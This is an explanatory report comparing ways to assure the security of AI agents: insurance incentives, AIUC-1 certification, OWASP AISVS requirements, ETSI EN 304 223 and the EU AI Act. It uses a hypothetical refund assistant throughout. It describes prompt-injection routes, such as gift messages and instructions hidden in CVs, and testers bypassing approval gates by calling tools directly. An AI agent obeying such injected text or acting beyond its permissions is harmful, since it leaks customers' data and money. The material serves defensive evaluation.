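An insurer that pays when an AI agent fails has a reason to care whether the agent's security works, whereas an auditor usually gets the same fee either way. Suppose 200 companies each pay $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover, so the insurer collects $4 million. If 1% of them have a total loss each year, it pays out $2 million. If it accepts careless companies and the rate rises to 3%, it pays out $6 million and loses money. A standard strict enough to keep the rate at 1% would therefore save the insurer $4 million a year.

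Insurers have used this kind of pressure before. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many began to insist that companies require more than a password for remote logins. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some insurers had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer service chatbots. *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that commercial insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms.

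The incentive depends on who pays the claims. A company can sell a policy and pass the risk to a larger insurer in return for a commission. If the commission were 15% on $4 million in premiums, the seller would receive $600,000 whether claims came to $2 million or $6 million. It would suffer only later, if the larger insurer raised its prices or withdrew. A buyer who trusts AIUC-1 because of the insurance should therefore ask how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

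Even an insurer that bears the whole loss can protect itself without improving anyone's security, by charging more, setting a low coverage limit or refusing to cover prompt injection. It also has little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. For example, if the refund assistant leaks Ana's address and she never discovers how the attacker got it, the insurer pays nothing.

AIUC has conflicting incentives. If it refuses a certificate, it may lose both certification and insurance business. Granting one too easily may lead to claims, but AIUC collects the fees immediately and the claims may come years later. Some companies involved also have more than one role. AI Era lists ElevenLabs as both a certified company and a technical contributor to the standard, and Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. Contributors may know a lot about how agents fail, but they also benefit if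 their own products pass.

A more basic difficulty is the lack of data on losses. Insurers can price car insurance well because they have records of millions of crashes. Suppose an insurer covers 20 certified agents. If each has a 1% chance of a serious loss in a year, the chance of a year with no serious losses is 82%. If each has a 3% chance, it is still 54%. A year without claims is therefore weak evidence that the standard is strict enough.

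Losses from AI agents may also occur at the same time. If many certified agents use the same model or the same gateway, such as LiteLLM, one flaw could lead to dozens of claims in a week after years with few or none. An insurer that treated its customers' risks as independent would set its premiums too low.

The policy's terms give the retailer some evidence of the agent's security. An insurer that covers losses from prompt injection, with a high limit and few exclusions, is risking its own money on that security. A lower premium for certified agents would also be a good sign, though a company that sells both the certificate and the policy might offer the discount as marketing.

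### Whether certified agents fail less often

No published evidence shows that agents with any of these certificates suffer fewer or smaller security failures than similar agents without them. KPMG and Fieldguide have announced that their products passed, which shows that the products met the standard when they were audited. Attackers may not have targeted the products since then, or the companies may have kept any incidents private.

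A useful comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need many of each, because serious incidents are probably rare. If certification cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 similar uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The researcher would also have to adjust for careful companies being more likely to seek certification and well-known products attracting more attackers.

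Attacking the agents directly would give an answer sooner. The same testers could spend a week on each of 40 agents that do similar work, 20 certified and 20 uncertified, adapting their attacks to each agent without knowing whether it was certified. If they could make 16 of the uncertified agents leak data or misuse a tool, but only 6 of the certified ones, that would be strong evidence that certified agents are safer. To find out whether certification had made them safer, the testers would have to attack the same agents before and after their assessments.

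## Technical requirements that can be checked: OWASP AISVS and ETSI EN 304 223

Certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 mostly cover how an organisation manages its AI. To check whether a particular application has the right safeguards, a buyer needs requirements for the application itself that a tester can mark as met or unmet. OWASP published such a list, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), in June 2026. ETSI, a European standards body, had published a more general one, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, by contrast, is a list of risks.

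### What "tested against the Top 10" leaves open

Steve Wilson, a security executive, wrote the first draft of the Top 10 alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. The 2026 edition, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September, draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. "Excessive agency", giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, is third on the new list. LiteLLM made this mistake when it gave its coding agents an owner's token.

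The ranking helps developers decide which risks to prioritize, but it doesn't define what counts as passing. To test the clothing retailer's refund assistant for excessive agency, the third risk, one tester might ask the assistant what it can do and record a harmless answer. Another might call the refund tool directly and request $200.01. Both could truthfully report that they had tested for excessive agency, but only the second would discover that nothing in the code enforces the $200 limit. A vendor that sent ten prompts, one per risk, could claim to have covered the whole list.

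Some vendors publish how much they test. In March 2026, SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) announced a trial of guardrail products that was "aligned" with the Top 10. The trial had 24 attack scenarios and eight that checked whether the product wrongly blocked harmless messages. Only three of the attack scenarios concerned document search, so a company buying a guardrail for a RAG application could see that this part of the trial was small. It would still need to ask how many attempts each scenario included and whether the attacks adapted to the product.

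The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. This saves work for a company that has to answer to several regulators, but a vendor could also exaggerate its testing by running one weak test and advertising alignment with every framework linked to it.

### How AISVS works

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* treats the Top 10 as a way to raise awareness and AISVS as the detailed controls against those risks. The current version, 1.0, came out on 24 June 2026 at OWASP's conference in Vienna, according to Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026). It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters:

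1. Training data
2. Input validation
3. Model lifecycle and changes
4. Infrastructure and deployment
5. Access control and identity
6. The supply chain for models
7. Model behaviour and output
8. Memory and search indexes
9. Agents
10. MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools
11. Resistance to adversarial attacks
12. Monitoring and logging

Each requirement has a level. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for targets such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends that most live systems aim for at least Level 2. The refund assistant should do so because it handles customers' addresses and pays out money.

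An accompanying wiki suggests how to check each requirement and what evidence to collect. At half an hour each, all 191 would take one person about 12 working days, so companies may be tempted to question developers instead of testing. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes how this testing firm sends AISVS questionnaires to development teams before or during development. This takes little effort and can catch a bad design early. But a developer who writes "the refund tool enforces the limit" may be describing the plan, or may not know about a second route to the payment system. A buyer should therefore ask whether an AISVS report contains test results or only developers' answers.

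### Three requirements and whether two testers would agree

The first two requirements below come from *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the chapter on agents in an April 2026 draft of AISVS. The third is from version 1.0.

**Access control outside the model.** Requirement 9.6.4 in the draft states that application code or a policy engine, never the model, must enforce all access decisions. To check this, a tester logs in as Ben and calls the order lookup directly with Ana's order number. The tester then reads the code to confirm that the customer's identity comes from the verified sender, not from the model.

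Two testers would agree that the original refund assistant fails, because the lookup returns Ana's record. They might disagree about the $200 limit, which one could call an access decision and the other a business rule. Passing is also harder to establish than failing, because "all" includes every tool. If a host has 40 tools and one lacks a check, a tester who samples ten tools at random has a 75% chance of missing it, so two honest testers could reach opposite results on the same application.

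Requirement 9.2.1 in the draft requires a gate that blocks privileged or irreversible actions until a person approves them. The tester asks for a $250 refund, confirms that no money moves without approval, and then tries to bypass the gate by calling the payment function directly.

Testers would agree less often here. The draft gives financial transfers as an example of an action that needs approval, but the refund assistant pays refunds of up to $200 without it. A strict tester would fail the assistant, while another would accept the retailer's decision that small refunds are low-risk, since the draft leaves the definition of high-risk actions to a separate policy. They could resolve this by agreeing on a list of high-risk actions before the test.

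The gate can also work as required while the employee approves every request. A companion requirement helps a little by making each request show the complete amount, recipient and scope, so the employee can at least see what they are approving. However, most testers in Anthropic's experiment still let a clearly dangerous command through.

Requirement C9.4.3 of AISVS 1.0 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The tester asks for the replacement schedule and compares it with the dates on which the company issued its current keys and tokens. Two testers should nearly always agree, because the check mostly involves reading dates.

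The testers would agree, but the requirement is fairly weak because it sets no maximum interval between credential replacements. An attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after it leaked. A 90-day schedule would have replaced the key by then. A yearly schedule would also meet the requirement, but if the key had leaked at a random point in the year, there would be about a 63% chance that it still worked 136 days later. The testers might still disagree about whether a master key to an agent platform counts as an agent's identity credential.

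The April draft of this requirement also called for rapid revocation when a company suspects a compromise. The version 1.0 wording, C9.4.3, doesn't, so a buyer worried about leaked keys should ask about revocation separately. The requirement also had a different number in the draft, where 9.4.3 covered audit logs that nobody can secretly alter. OWASP therefore recommends including the version in any reference, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". If a contract gives only the number, that number could refer to a different requirement after the next revision.

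Testers can also agree completely that an application meets a requirement even when its safeguard hardly works. *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to an AISVS draft, lists a ruleset or service that detects prompt injection as the control for requirement 2.1.1. A tester who only confirmed that such a service was running would pass an application protected by PIGuard, which caught 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks in Liu's comparison. The tester also needs to measure how many attacks the service catches.

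### From a British code to a European standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in early 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April. Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, traces the specification to Britain's public consultation on the code. ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British code was due to change to match the European standard.

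ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, has 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave the same number of provisions for the earlier specification. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

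| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Keep people responsible | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
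| Deployment | 10. Inform users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

The standard is voluntary, so a "shall" binds a company only if it claims to follow the standard or has agreed in a contract to do so. Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and on system operators, who deploy it. Some apply to data custodians, who control the data and decide who may use it. One company can have several of these roles. For example, the retailer's host is a developer if it wrote the refund assistant and also an operator if it runs it. The others' duties to users are mainly to inform and protect them, but users must also protect sensitive data.

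Several safeguards that mattered in earlier cases are only recommendations. Developers and operators must test a system before release but need not use independent testers. Developers need not repeat the security tests after a major update. Operators must log what the system and its users do but need not analyse the logs. A host could therefore meet every "shall" on testing and monitoring even if it tested the refund assistant only once, without independent testers, and never checked its logs for attacks.

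One of the more forceful provisions requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. LiteLLM's agents would have failed this requirement because they had their owner's token.

EN 304 223 contains no test procedure. It refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for that, which techUK described in January 2026 as still in development. A company that claims conformity should be able to say which method it used and who applied it.

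ETSI took a similar approach to internet-connected consumer devices, with a standard that sets general goals and a separate specification for assessing products against them. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal security office as saying that the specification makes test results comparable. Without a similar specification for AI, two assessors could use quite different tests and both report that a product conforms.

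### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a regulation from June 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must deal with poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but an outsider who uses hidden text to change a system's output fits its general description.

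High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in products that already need safety assessments, such as medical devices. David C's example of software that scores CVs would normally be high-risk, so its provider would have to protect it against instructions that a candidate hides in a CV. A clothing shop's refund assistant would not normally be high-risk, even though it can leak addresses and lose money.

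*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs and colleagues, criticises the Act's reliance on procedures from other product laws, because the resulting classification does not properly reflect AI-specific risks. For most high-risk uses outside those product laws, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, so a declaration of conformity for the CV software may involve no outside tester.

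The Act originally applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Some guidance, such as the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, predates the approval of the amendments, so buyers should check the date on any guidance they use. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. This protection doesn't secure the applications customers build on the model, such as a refund tool.

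Following EN 304 223 or AISVS gives a provider no legal presumption that it meets Article 15. The Act grants that presumption for harmonised standards that European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request and the EU's Official Journal has listed. The "EN" prefix shows only that a text is a European standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, lists "None" under related directives and regulations. AISVS doesn't come from a European standards body.

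Other European bodies are writing the security standard for the Act, which was still a draft in November 2026 according to the OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project. Until the Official Journal lists a standard, the provider of the CV software has to find its own way to show that its security is appropriate. Results from AISVS tests could be useful evidence, but a regulator would not have to accept them.

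### Precise and general requirements

For MCP connections, according to Beard in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, software must check the access token on every request and validate its claims under OAuth 2.1, a set of rules for giving programs limited access. The claims are statements in the token, such as who issued it, which service it is for and when it expires. A tester can send an expired token, a token meant for another service and a nonsense token. The software fails if it accepts any of them. This test would have quickly exposed the flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, which accepted the letter "a" as a token.

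This requirement will become outdated. If MCP adopts a better way to control access, a product that uses it could fail the requirement as worded while an older product passes. OWASP can revise AISVS, and has begun work on version 1.01, but a three-year contract may still refer to version 1.0. The requirement also covers only tokens, and a valid token does not stop a gift message from redirecting the refund assistant.

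Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 is much more general. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This would cover the gift message, and probably attacks that have not been invented yet.

Hardly any product could meet this provision if it were read literally, because determined attackers have broken every leading model tested. An assessor must therefore decide how much resistance is enough, but the provision gives no attack method or success rate. One host might submit a score from 500 stock prompts, while another submits a CaMeL-style design with the results of adaptive attacks. Both could claim to meet the provision, and an assessor would struggle to prove the first host wrong.

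The retailer can include both kinds of requirement in its contract. The general requirement might state that no email, attachment or gift message may cause the assistant to reveal another customer's order or refund more than $200 on one order. The contract can then list tests to check whether the assistant currently meets that requirement, including direct calls to both tools and adaptive attacks through each source of text. The retailer and the host can update the tests each year without renegotiating the general requirement.
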